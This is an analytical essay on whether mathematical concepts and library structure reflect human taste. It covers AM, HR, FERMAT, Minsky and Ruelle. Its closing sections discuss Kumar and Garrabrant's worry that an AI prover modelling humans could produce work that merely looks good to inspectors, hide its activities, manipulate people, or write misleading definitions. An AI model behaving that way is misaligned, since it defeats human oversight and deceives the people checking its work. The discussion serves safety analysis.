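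The effect also depends on the learner. When the test theorems started from slightly more complicated expressions than the training theorems, the transformer's success rate fell by about a quarter, while the graph network's fell by at most 3%. But all these tests used the same axioms and handwritten rules, so they measure the effect of variety only within one designer's system.

MetaGen provides a more direct test of whether resemblance to human theorems matters. When Wang and Deng withheld all human proofs, a prover trained on the random generator's theorems proved 346 test theorems. Provers trained on theorems from two generators rewarded for human-like output proved 351 and 357. The gains from imitating human taste, 5 and 11 theorems, are small and could be partly chance. All three generators built their theorems from human ones, so the comparison measures the benefit of making the output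 more human-like, but not how much the human source theorems helped the prover.

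## Programs that invent concepts, from AM to FERMAT

The synthetic generators combine concepts that people gave them and have no measure of which results are worth following up. A smaller group of programs also makes new definitions and scores them to decide what to explore next. These scores are explicit attempts to put mathematical taste into a program, which makes it easier to trace where that taste came from.

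### From sets to prime numbers

AM, which Lenat (1976) describes in *AM*, was an early program that invented concepts. It started with 115 concepts about sets, lists and operations on them, but none about numbers. It also had about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. One was that if a condition is very rarely true, a weaker version of it might be more interesting. AM had no notion of proof, so it could test its conjectures only on examples. Lenat wanted the starting concepts to be ones that a four-year-old might have, but also enough to rediscover much of known mathematics.

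AM kept a list of possible tasks, such as finding examples of a concept, and carried out the one with the highest priority. Whenever a heuristic proposed a task, it attached a reason with a rating. Let $R_1, R_2, \dots$ be the ratings of a task's reasons. Let $A$, $F$ and $C$ be the "worth" of the type of action, of the part of the concept's description that it works on, and of the concept itself, each on a scale up to 1,000. The priority was

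$$\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\sqrt{R_1^2 + R_2^2 + \cdots}}{1000}\right) \times (0.2A + 0.3F + 0.5C).$$

In Lenat's example, the task is to check the examples of prime numbers, with A = 100, F = 700, C = 800 and reasons rated 200, 300, 200 and 500. The priority is 0.648 × 630, or about 408. Lenat wrote this formula as a first guess and never found a reason to change it.

The table follows one of AM's best runs from sets to primes.

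| Task | What AM did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 41–42 | Found few examples of equal structures and weakened equality | Having the same size |
| 44 | Built one standard representative for each size | Numbers |
| 57 | Replaced each element of one collection with a copy of another | Multiplication |
| 90 | Inverted multiplication | All factorizations of a number |
| 144 | Merged the factorizations | Divisors |
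| 149–152 | Separated numbers with 0, 1, 2 and 3 divisors | Primes |

AM reached numbers through a starting concept called Canonize. Canonize looks for a function f such that two structures have the same size exactly when f turns them into equal structures. Replacing every element with the symbol T does this. Both {a, b, c} and {x, y, z} become (T T T), which served as AM's number three. To multiply two by three, AM replaced each T in (T T) with (T T T) and merged the pieces, which gives six Ts.

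AM arrived at primes through a heuristic for examining extreme cases, which led it to look at numbers with very few divisors. It found no number with 0 divisors and only one with 1. The numbers with 3 divisors were all squares, and their square roots all had 2 divisors. In another run, this pattern raised the score of the numbers with 2 divisors from 100 to 600, and the human user named them "Primes".

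AM defined about 200 concepts. Lenat judged about 130 of them acceptable, including two dozen significant ones. AM also conjectured that every number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way, and that every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes, which is Goldbach's conjecture. It predicted that the first would be useful and the second "cute but useless". These predictions came from a rule Lenat had written, which favours conjectures that link a concept to the operation used to define it. AM had defined primes through divisors, so the rule favoured the conjecture about multiplication over the one about addition. Many number theorists have worked on Goldbach's conjecture, so they evidently judge conjectures by other standards.

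### How much the representation contributed

Lenat tested how much AM depended on its scores by giving all the starting concepts the same worth. AM made largely the same discoveries in the same order, but each took about three times as long. Choosing at random among the top 20 tasks also slowed AM by a factor of about three. When Lenat removed the concept of equality, however, AM never discovered numbers. The scores therefore affected AM's speed more than what it discovered, which depended on the concepts and heuristics Lenat had supplied.

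Ritchie and Hanna (1984) criticized AM as an example of artificial intelligence research that builds large, impressive programs without clearly stating the theory behind them. They called AM's techniques "somewhat obscure" despite its performance.

AM's route to primes contains an example of such obscurity. Its factorizations use only numbers above 1, so those of 12 are (12), (2 6), (2 2 3) and (3 4). Merging them gives the divisors 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12, but not 1. By that definition a prime would have one divisor, yet AM found primes among the numbers with two. The 1 must have come from somewhere else, perhaps from the user, who gave AM a faster method for finding divisors. The user also gave it methods for square roots and factorizations, although Lenat describes the run as unaided.

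Lenat's explanation of AM's success changed over time. His *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* attributes AM's power to its large body of heuristics. *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, by Lenat and Brown, gives much of the credit to Lisp, the programming language in which AM stored its concepts. Lisp has mathematical roots, and small changes to a short Lisp definition of a mathematical concept often produce another meaningful concept.

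Equality shows how this can happen. In outline, a Lisp-style test of whether two lists are equal looks like this:

```text
equal(x, y):
    if x or y is empty or a single symbol:
        return whether x and y are identical
    return equal(first(x), first(y)) and equal(rest(x), rest(y))
```

The last line compares the first elements of the two lists and then the rest. If we delete the comparison of first elements, the function tests whether the lists have the same length. If we delete the other comparison, it tests whether they begin with the same element. AM obtained both concepts by generalizing equality. If it had stored equality as a character-by-character comparison of the lists' printed text, deleting part of the code would probably have given nothing useful.

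Lenat later tried the same approach on heuristics, but altering their code almost always produced useless rules. This supports the explanation that AM's changes succeeded because Lisp fitted mathematics, since similar changes failed in a subject it didn't fit. AM is thus an early documented case in which a program's discoveries depended partly on the representation its designer chose. For example, the concept of lists of equal length didn't have to be programmed in, because AM could reach it with one deletion from the definition of equality.

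### HR and a concept its designers had not planned

HR, which Simon Colton, Alan Bundy and Toby Walsh described in 2000, replaced AM's hundreds of heuristics with a small set of rules for building concepts and a few measures of interest. Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, reimplemented five of the measures:

- **Novelty** concerns how many other concepts have the same examples.
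- **Parsimony** favours concepts with few inputs and outputs.
- **Productivity** is the share of concepts that the program built from this one.
- **Applicability** is the share of known objects that are examples of the concept.
- **Comprehensibility** is 1 divided by the number of steps it took to build the concept.

HR's best-known invention is the refactorable numbers, which are divisible by their number of divisors. For example, 12 has six divisors and is divisible by 6. The first few are 1, 2, 8, 9, 12 and 18. Colton published results about them in the *Journal of Integer Sequences* in 1999, and other mathematicians have since added more. Curtis Cooper and Robert Kennedy had studied them in 1990 under the name "tau numbers".

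The definition has consequences that aren't obvious from the way a program builds it. For instance, every odd refactorable number n is a square. The number of divisors of n divides n, so it is odd too. Divisors come in pairs, d and n/d, so their number can be odd only if some d equals n/d, which makes n equal to d².

This is hard to see from the measures. The table shows scores for four concepts that rules like HR's can build from "x divides y", with the numbers from 1 to 20 as the known objects.

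| Concept | Steps | Comprehensibility | Applicability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divisible by 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Prime | 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Has exactly three divisors | 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Refactorable | 3 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

Both measures rank even numbers above primes. Comprehensibility does not distinguish primes from numbers with three divisors, which people rarely study separately because they are the squares of primes.

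### How FERMAT builds a theory

Tsoukalas and colleagues built FERMAT, which generalizes HR and treats the growth of a theory as a sequence of moves. A state is a graph of all the definitions, conjectures and theorems so far, with arrows from each item to those made from it. Most definitions have a symbolic form, a Python function that checks particular cases, and a store of examples and non-examples.

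Each action adds a definition, adds a conjecture, or tries to settle a conjecture. Nine rules make definitions. Four more make conjectures that one concept implies another, that two are equivalent, that a concept has no examples, or that its only examples are those on a given finite list. In number theory, the automatic prover Z3 tries to prove or refute the conjectures.

Five applications of the rules lead from counting to primes:

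| Rule | What it does here | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Map Iterate | Adds 1 to x, n times | x + n |
| Map Iterate | Starts at 0 and adds x, n times | x × n |
| Exists | Asks whether some n gives x × n = y | x divides y |
| Size | Counts the x that divide y | Number of divisors of y |
| Specialize | Requires this number to be 2 | y is prime |

Applying Map Iterate to multiplication, starting from 1, gives powers. A single rule thus takes the program from counting to addition, multiplication and powers, much as the deletion in Lisp took AM from equality to size. FERMAT's rules also include Compose, which was a starting concept in AM, and Match (called Coalesce in AM), which sets two inputs equal and so turns multiplication into squaring. In both systems, the people who chose these operations already knew arithmetic.

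### Evolving a measure of interest

Tsoukalas and colleagues didn't write FERMAT's main measures of interest by hand. Their method, EvoAbstract, has a language model write them as short Python programs:

1. GPT-4o-mini receives some successful scoring programs, together with a description of the features it can use, such as a concept's examples and the steps that built it. It then writes new programs.
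2. FERMAT explores mathematics 16 times with each new program, using the program's scores to choose its actions.
3. A program's fitness is the average number of concepts, conjectures and theorems it reaches from a fixed list.
4. The fittest programs serve as models for the next round. Four populations evolve in parallel for 64 rounds.
5. Every eight rounds, the language model picks out useful pieces of successful programs and stores them for reuse.

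Without the last step, the method is essentially FunSearch, an earlier system for evolving programs.

A made-up example shows how such a change can alter a program's taste. Suppose a program scores each concept by adding its comprehensibility and applicability, so that even numbers score 1.5, primes 0.9 and refactorable numbers 0.63. The language model then adds half a point for each different rule used to construct a concept. Refactorable numbers use three rules (Size, Compose and Match), so they rise to 2.13 and overtake even numbers at 2.0 and primes at 1.9. If the list contains primes but not refactorable numbers, the new program will tend to waste time on refactorable numbers, reach fewer listed items and drop out. EvoAbstract did produce a score for the diversity of rules, as well as variants of HR's applicability.

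For number theory, the list has 180 items from an introductory textbook of problems used to train the US olympiad team. They range from basic properties such as reflexivity to Goldbach's conjecture. Another 67 items concern a finite field with 27 elements, a number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide (except by 0). The table shows the average number of listed items reached in a 60-second exploration.

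| Source of the scores | From zero, successor and equality | From eight arithmetic concepts | Finite field |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random actions) | 4.68 | 4.44 | 2.33 |
| Novelty | 4.50 | 5.14 | 2.26 |
| Parsimony | 4.94 | 4.85 | 2.56 |
| Applicability | 4.95 | 5.71 | 2.89 |
| Comprehensibility | 8.23 | 8.55 | 5.38 |
| HR's measures, equally weighted | 6.57 | 5.93 | 3.93 |
| GPT-4o, average of 64 programs | 5.26 | 6.46 | 2.36 |
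| GPT-4o, best of 64 programs | 8.21 | 9.45 | 3.50 |
| FunSearch | 10.23 | 22.41 | 11.34 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.62 | 23.98 | 9.82 |

Evolution clearly helped, especially from the richer arithmetic start, where it reached more than twice as many items as any other method. The library of reusable pieces made no clear difference. EvoAbstract's lead of 1.57 over FunSearch from the richer arithmetic start is small compared with the standard deviation of 10.5 across EvoAbstract's four runs, and FunSearch did better from the other two starts.

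Starting from zero and successor, the evolved programs reached addition, multiplication, divisibility and the number of divisors. Starting from the eight arithmetic concepts, they also reached powers and primes. But the 24 items found are only 13% of the list, and few of them were conjectures. In the finite field, the programs found the operation of adding three copies of an element, but not that the sum is always zero. Some of the best programs gave equality too high a score and filled the theory with empty statements.

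The novelty measure's poor result may be misleading. The formula printed in Tsoukalas and colleagues' paper gives a concept a higher score when many other concepts share its examples, which is the reverse of novelty. If the program used the formula in that form, the test is weak evidence about whether novelty is a useful guide.

### From handwritten rules to a textbook list

In AM, human taste came from heuristics that Lenat wrote, often after studying how mathematicians might have made a discovery. He called such heuristics "compiled hindsight". EvoAbstract replaces the handwritten measures with a language model trained on human text and with a list of what a textbook contains, but people still choose the starting concepts and the construction rules.

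The results suggest that feedback from the list improved the scoring programs more than the language model's general knowledge did. Without that feedback, the programs GPT-4o wrote did only slightly better on average than random actions, and worse than a simple preference for concepts with few steps. The large gains came after many rounds of keeping the programs that reached more listed items. Those rounds used a different model, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that extensive general knowledge of human mathematics isn't enough for a model to write down what makes a concept worth pursuing.

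Gangloff, whose own measure was fitted to mathematicians' selections, describes FERMAT's measure as learned from exploration, independently of what people select. This is true of the scoring programs' inputs, which describe only the theory built so far, but the programs' fitness does depend on people's selections, because people selected every item on the list.

### What rediscovery is evidence of

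A program might arrive at primes because they are a natural concept that any explorer of arithmetic would find, or because people who knew about primes built a program that would find them. Lenat counted an idea as new only if neither the author nor the user of AM had known it. Otherwise, Lenat warned, the author's heuristics "might unconsciously encode a path" to it.

FERMAT's evolved programs can't meet that standard, because they were selected for finding items on set lists. The published scores use the same lists, so they don't show whether the programs would favour human concepts in general. Random actions are a more neutral baseline. Starting from zero, successor and equality, they reached 4.68 listed items, almost half as many as the best evolved programs. The rules and starting concepts therefore lead to some human concepts even without a measure of interestingness, though people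 chose those rules too.

AM and HR each offer a stronger case. AM used its heuristic about extremes to look for numbers with unusually many divisors as well as unusually few. It arrived at numbers that have more divisors than any smaller number, such as 12 and 24. Lenat first thought this was a waste of time, but then found the numbers interesting enough to develop a small theory of them. He later learned that Srinivasa Ramanujan had defined them in 1915. As with HR's refactorable numbers, a program and a mathematician reached the concept separately, which is evidence that simple searches and human curiosity can lead to the same ideas. But there are only two such cases here, and both concern the number of divisors.

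Reaching a concept by several routes may also be a sign that it is natural, but this is probably not enough to make the concept interesting to people. AM derived multiplication in four ways, including as repeated addition and from pairs of elements of two sets. When Lenat added some concepts from geometry, AM kept returning to a relation between two triangles that share an angle and have parallel sides opposite it. Lenat knew of no common name for this relation and called it "timberline". If people had found it interesting, they would presumably have named it.

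Counting rediscoveries also gives credit for concepts that a program does nothing with. AM constructed exponentiation under the name "Coa-repeat2-Times", examined it, found nothing special and moved on. This would count as a success on a list like FERMAT's, although AM had failed to find what makes exponentiation worth defining. Unlisted concepts affect the count only by using up the program's 60 seconds, however many it produces.

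In a more convincing test, one group would choose the rules and starting concepts without knowing which list another group would use. The scoring programs could evolve on half of the list and then be tested on the other half, or evolve on number theory and be tested on finite fields. Publishing the unlisted concepts that scored as highly as the listed ones would also help mathematicians judge whether any of them deserve a name.

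## Human choice, limited resources and mathematical necessity across the cases

FERMAT's discoveries depend both on arithmetic and on the people who chose its rules, and most of the other cases are similarly mixed. The table compares all nine cases, and its last column gives the best explanation for each layer: human interest, limited resources, tooling or mathematics itself. Limited resources include limits that any prover would face, because the cases rarely separate these from specifically human limits.

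| Case | Layer | After renaming | After inlining lemmas | After synthetic replacement | Most likely source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising concepts | Definitions and conventions | Survives | Survives | Basic laws survive, conventions may not | Mathematics for the laws, human interest and tooling for the conventions |
| Predicting which theorems people single out | Choice of statements | Mostly survives | Weaker, because chains of lemmas disappear | Untested | Human interest |
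| Compression of Mathlib | Nested definitions and lemmas | Survives | Lost, but nobody could write out the result | Other layers would probably form | Limited resources |
| Library order | Order and theorem list | Survives | Main theorems keep their order | Lost | Human interest for the list, tooling for imports |
| Cut elimination | Division into lemmas | Survives | Traces remain | Programs recover some human lemmas | Limited resources |
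| Proof style | Steps and habits | Survives | Steps remain, inline claims can go | AI-written proofs differ | Human interest (purpose and review) and tooling |
| Bare axioms | A prover's own theorems | Survives | Theorems remain | Human axioms and rewards remain | Mathematics, steered by human rewards |
| Synthetic generators | Vocabulary and sampling rules | Survives | Survives | Designers' choices remain | Human interest |
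| Inventing concepts | New definitions | Survives | Survives unless someone unfolds them | Human rules and starting concepts remain | Mathematics and human interest together |

Renaming leaves the layer largely intact in every row. Synthetic replacement often moves the human choices from the theorems to the program that generates them. The "limited resources" entries are the least certain because, although AI-written libraries also have layers and lemmas, the models that wrote them learned from human mathematics.

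### Minsky's small machines

Marvin Minsky's *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985) gives the best argument that a mind unlike ours would build much the same library. Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, thought people could talk to aliens because every problem-solver has limited time, space and materials, and so has to break hard problems into easier ones, describe things by their parts and remember what worked. He also expected any general intelligence to be able to treat a whole thought as one component of another, much as a sentence can contain a clause. Definitions and lemmas let a prover do this in a library, so if Minsky is right, any capable prover would build its library in layers.

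Minsky's more surprising argument is that simple useful ideas are sparse. He and a student, Daniel Bobrow, listed Turing machines, simple model computers that each follow a finite set of rules. Among the first few thousand, some stopped, many erased their input and most soon repeated the same steps forever. The few that did anything interesting all counted, in the sense that they kept making a string of symbols one symbol longer. Minsky concluded that a machine that counted differently would have to be much more complicated, so any mind that searches through simple processes should find ordinary counting first.

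A rough calculation shows why this is plausible. There are about two million programs of at most 20 bits, so they can produce at most about two million of the roughly $10^{30}$ possible 100-bit outputs. If two of these programs produce outputs that closely resemble each other, they are probably doing the same thing rather than matching by coincidence.

Arithmetic is also hard to change slightly. Suppose 139 and 145 were the same number. Subtracting 139 from both gives 0 = 6, so 4 + 5 = 9 = 3, and a sum can be smaller than either of its parts. Such systems exist (a clock face is one), but Minsky points out that they are useless for keeping track of real things. Or suppose 2 + 2 were 5 and every other sum stayed the same. A program for this needs only one extra line, but then (2 + 2) + 1 = 6 while 2 + (2 + 1) = 5. So arithmetic is rigid partly because of the laws we want numbers to obey, and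 not only because short programs are scarce.

The cases support Minsky's view of arithmetic. Any structure that satisfies the six lemmas about addition is a copy of the natural numbers, no matter who wrote the lemmas.

Algebra is less rigid. Among the cases, the list of short laws that Bolan and colleagues studied most resembles Minsky's list of machines. Many entries in both lists are trivial, but the remaining laws fall into 1,414 groups with different consequences, whereas Minsky's interesting machines all did the same thing. A searcher working through these laws would find many simple alternatives, and which ones it developed might depend on its interests.

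People and programs can share a concept without sharing a taste in theorems about it. MINIMO received human axioms for groups, but its longest proof in the last round was of a padded statement about the identity element. Minsky cites AM as a program that discovered many principles of arithmetic through an evolutionary search, but AM is weak support for his arguments because Lenat supplied its starting concepts and heuristics. Minsky called his arguments "very weak" and expected sparseness to fail for complicated ideas, which can have many variations.

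### Ruelle's visitor from outer space

The mathematical physicist David Ruelle makes the best case that our mathematics could have been different. In *Conversations on Mathematics with a Visitor from Outer Space* (1998), he imagines talking with Pallas, an alien who is writing a dissertation on what is peculiar about human mathematics. Pallas insists that logical truth is absolute, so 137 is prime for everyone, but says that mathematical style depends enormously on the mind that produces it.

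Compared with a computer, the human brain is slow and bad at long formal arguments, and its short-term memory holds only about seven items, but it is good at vision and at finding patterns. Ruelle uses these traits to explain features of human mathematics. Greek geometry relies on visual intuition, and its lettered drawings serve as an external memory. Because people can't concentrate for long, they divide long proofs into meaningful pieces and value economy. It would hardly matter if a proof checked by a computer were a tenth longer than necessary.

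Ruelle also compares two facts:

$$3^2 + 4^2 = 5^2, \qquad 3^3 + 4^3 + 5^3 = 6^3.$$

We can say the first is about a right-angled triangle, but it's much less clear what the second means. A mind with no interest in shapes might find the first no more meaningful than the second. Ruelle (2000) suggests in *Mathematical platonism reconsidered* that the value we place on concepts may itself reflect our limited memory and attention.

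Ruelle (1988), in *Is Our Mathematics Natural?*, goes further and guesses that the core of an alien mathematics may have little in common with ours. He uses an analogy to answer the common view among mathematicians that the many connections between their fields are a sign that the core is natural. In a space with enough dimensions, any number of equal marbles can all touch one another, so our marbles and the aliens' could all be in contact without any marble belonging to both sets. Likewise, two bodies of mathematics could have many connections but little shared content.

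Ruelle's evidence comes from statistical mechanics, the physics of systems with very many parts. Physicists introduced entropy to measure randomness in these systems. Claude Shannon used the idea to define information, which gave mathematicians a way to measure the randomness of systems that change over time. Ruelle argues that pure mathematics would have taken a very long time to reach such concepts without physics. This is good evidence that outside circumstances affect when mathematicians find an idea, but weaker evidence that the final content of mathematics would differ, because aliens might also reach an idea that is useful in pure mathematics by another route.

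*The nature of properly human mathematics* (Ruelle, 2023) attributes people's use of concepts and structures at least partly to our limited memory, our slowness and our use of natural language, "together with logical necessity". Several cases fit the role it gives to human limits. Most of AlphaGeometry's synthetic theorems lack the symmetry of the theorems people have found, so geometry doesn't force everyone to prefer symmetry. OpenAI's library also achieves a smaller share of the available compression than human research projects do, as one would expect if machines have less need for economy. But human limits don't explain why libraries have layers at all, since no computer could write out Mathlib without them.

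In 1988 Ruelle also predicted that computers would compete with mathematicians within fifty to a hundred and fifty years. He expected them to produce different kinds of proofs and, more importantly, different kinds of theorems. In *Post-Human Mathematics* (2013), he repeats that creative computers may produce a very different sort of mathematics. Proofs in AI-written Lean do differ from those in human-written Lean, but much AI-written Lean formalizes theorems that people had already chosen, so it is a poor test of his prediction about theorems.

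Minsky and Ruelle disagree less than they seem to. Ruelle accepts that natural numbers and groups would have to appear sooner or later in human mathematics, and Minsky accepts that complicated ideas have alternatives. They disagree about how much of mathematics is inevitable. Barkeshli and colleagues compare the history of mathematics to biological evolution, in which natural laws impose strong constraints but chance events still affect the outcome. They imagine two groups of mathematicians who can ask an all-knowing oracle about provable mathematics but can't talk to each other, and ask whether the groups would end up with similar mathematics or drift apart indefinitely.

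Existing libraries can't show whether the features they share are mathematically necessary. Their authors all learned from a common tradition, so the agreement may only reflect what that tradition taught them to value. Gangloff makes a similar point about the weights that transfer between Mathlib, set.mm and HOL Light.

### The case for avoiding human models

It may matter for safety if a prover learns some of this human structure. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant use "human model" for a model that a system learns from expressions of human values, such as stated preferences, behaviour and approval. The term also covers models that imitate other aspects of human thinking. Such a model learns how people judge things, which can differ from what they would want on reflection.

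Their main concern is that a system's work is harder to check when the system models humans. In their example, an AI system designs a transit network for a new city, and people inspect the design before building it. If the system has no model of people, a design that looks good to them probably is good. If it has learned what people approve of, the design may only look good.

The following numbers are made up, but they show how large the effect could be. Suppose that 10% of the designs a system might produce are good, and that all of those look good to the inspectors. If 5% of the bad designs also look good, the probability that a design that passes inspection really is good is

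$$\frac{0.10}{0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.05} \approx 69\%.$$

If knowledge of the inspectors raises the share of bad designs that look good to 50%, the probability falls to about 18%. The inspectors are as careful as before, but their approval is much weaker evidence that a design is good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exams instead of the subject, which makes the exam score a poorer measure of what the student knows. They add that using a system without human models doesn't completely remove the problem, because people who keep rejecting and repairing systems until the output looks right also select for output that fools them, though more weakly.

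Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about programming errors. If a system ends up pursuing the wrong goal, they would rather the goal were about something abstract, such as puzzles, than about human preferences, because accidentally reversing the sign of a goal based on what people want could be terrible. A system that understands human psychology could also work out which mistakes people are likely to make, and use this to hide its activities or manipulate them. If its goal accurately reflects human values, other actors might threaten those values to control it. Detailed models of people might also be able to suffer, or might contain agents with their own goals, although Kumar and Garrabrant think human modelling makes such agents only slightly more likely.

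Theorem proving is one of the few tasks they describe as independent of humans. Whether Lean accepts a proof doesn't depend on what people find convincing, so knowing its audience doesn't help a prover get a proof accepted. But people still have to judge whether the definitions and the final statement mean what they intended. A system that writes its own definitions could in principle learn to write ones that look right but aren't, and knowledge of human habits would help it do so.

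### What a sanitized library could reveal about its authors

The cases best support the idea that a system could learn which theorems people tend to state. Dong and Ma's conjecturer learned this from Mathlib, and Gangloff's model used labels to predict which theorems people single out. Outside formal libraries, such predictions are much weaker. When Gangloff paired a result that later papers cited with an uncited one from the same paper, a score based on their statements and proofs ranked the cited one higher only 57% of the time. Choices made by a paper's author, such as stating a result in the introduction, predicted citations better, at about 63%. Even a system that learned these preferences might represent them only as patterns in the theorems, without representing that people produced those patterns.

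It is unclear whether the system could also work out that the library's human authors had poor memories. Mathlib's short entries might be evidence of this, but they could have other causes. AI-written libraries have longer proofs, so comparing the two kinds of library might help a system that knew which was which. No experiment has tried to infer the size of human working memory from a library, and deriving Ruelle's figure of seven items from these measurements would be speculation.

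There is better evidence that a library reveals a community's conventions, such as its treatment of 1/0, but identifying the community from them requires prior knowledge of several communities. Given only one renamed library, a system might detect that some files hide many declarations and others hide few, but this could mean either that there were several authors or that a single author had changed habits. Individual mathematicians have somewhat stable tastes, but Gangloff measured these by grouping papers under their authors' names. It is an open question whether a program could separate Mathlib's contributors without such labels.

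None of the cases revealed knowledge in a library's structure that would help to manipulate people. Manipulating someone requires knowing things like what they fear, whom they trust and how they react to pressure, and theorems about rings and filters contain little of this. The closest thing may be evidence of what reviewers miss. For example, a system could learn from the unused hypotheses in Mathlib that Mathlib's authors don't always notice unnecessary assumptions. But AI-written libraries have unused hypotheses too, and overlooking them doesn't make Lean's kernel, which checks every proof, easier to fool.

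Kumar and Garrabrant use mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another, in part of their argument. A library could score high on this measure without being dangerous, because many bits describe trivial choices, such as which of two unrelated lemmas comes first. But a single bit about how an inspector checks definitions might be very useful to a deceptive system. The risk therefore depends on what the information is about, which counting bits can't measure.

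A system that later read ordinary mathematical text could connect the habits in the library to the people who wrote it. But the system would probably learn far more about people from that text than from the library.

### What the prover would lose

If a sanitized library reveals little that helps to manipulate people, removing more of its structure adds little protection, and the harm to the prover could be much larger. Kumar and Garrabrant similarly suggest that human ways of thinking may work best for some tasks, and that the useful parts may carry information about people that is hard to separate out.

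The harm from discarding human work depends on which layer is removed. DeepHOL Zero lost only 3.6 percentage points when it trained without human proofs, so discarding proofs may do fairly little harm. Discarding the lemmas would probably weaken a prover more. Avigad compares a lemma to a software module, which other parts of a program can use without looking inside it. A prover without human lemmas would have to find its own, as Ota and colleagues' system did on a very small scale.

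Many of the strongest provers in these cases began as language models trained on human text, and a sanitized copy of Mathlib can't remove what they learned from that text. Developers who wanted to avoid its influence would have to train a prover from scratch, which may be more demanding than any change to the library. MINIMO's developers trained theirs this way, but nobody has measured how much performance is lost when model size and computation are held equal.

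AlphaGeometry, which learned only from synthetic theorems, is the best evidence that a system can sometimes lose little by not learning from human mathematics. However, plane geometry is a narrow subject, and AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine could solve many of the test problems without any learning.

People who want to understand a prover's work could lose something too. Avigad gives two proofs that if two numbers are each a sum of two squares, so is their product. One multiplies everything out:

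$$(a^2 + b^2)(c^2 + d^2) = (ac - bd)^2 + (ad + bc)^2.$$

For example, 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2², so 65 = 4² + 7². This proof uses only school algebra, but Avigad finds that it leaves the result mysterious. The other proof uses complex numbers $a + bi$, where $a$ and $b$ are integers, and defines their norm as $N(a + bi) = a^2 + b^2$. The norm of a product is the product of the norms, so the theorem follows at once, and the proof also explains why it holds.

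A prover with no human definitions could find the first proof, and Lean would accept it. But such a proof of a longer theorem might run to thousands of lines and contain no concept that a reader recognises. Kumar and Garrabrant want people to be able to check a system's work independently, which would be harder if people couldn't understand its definitions and lemmas.
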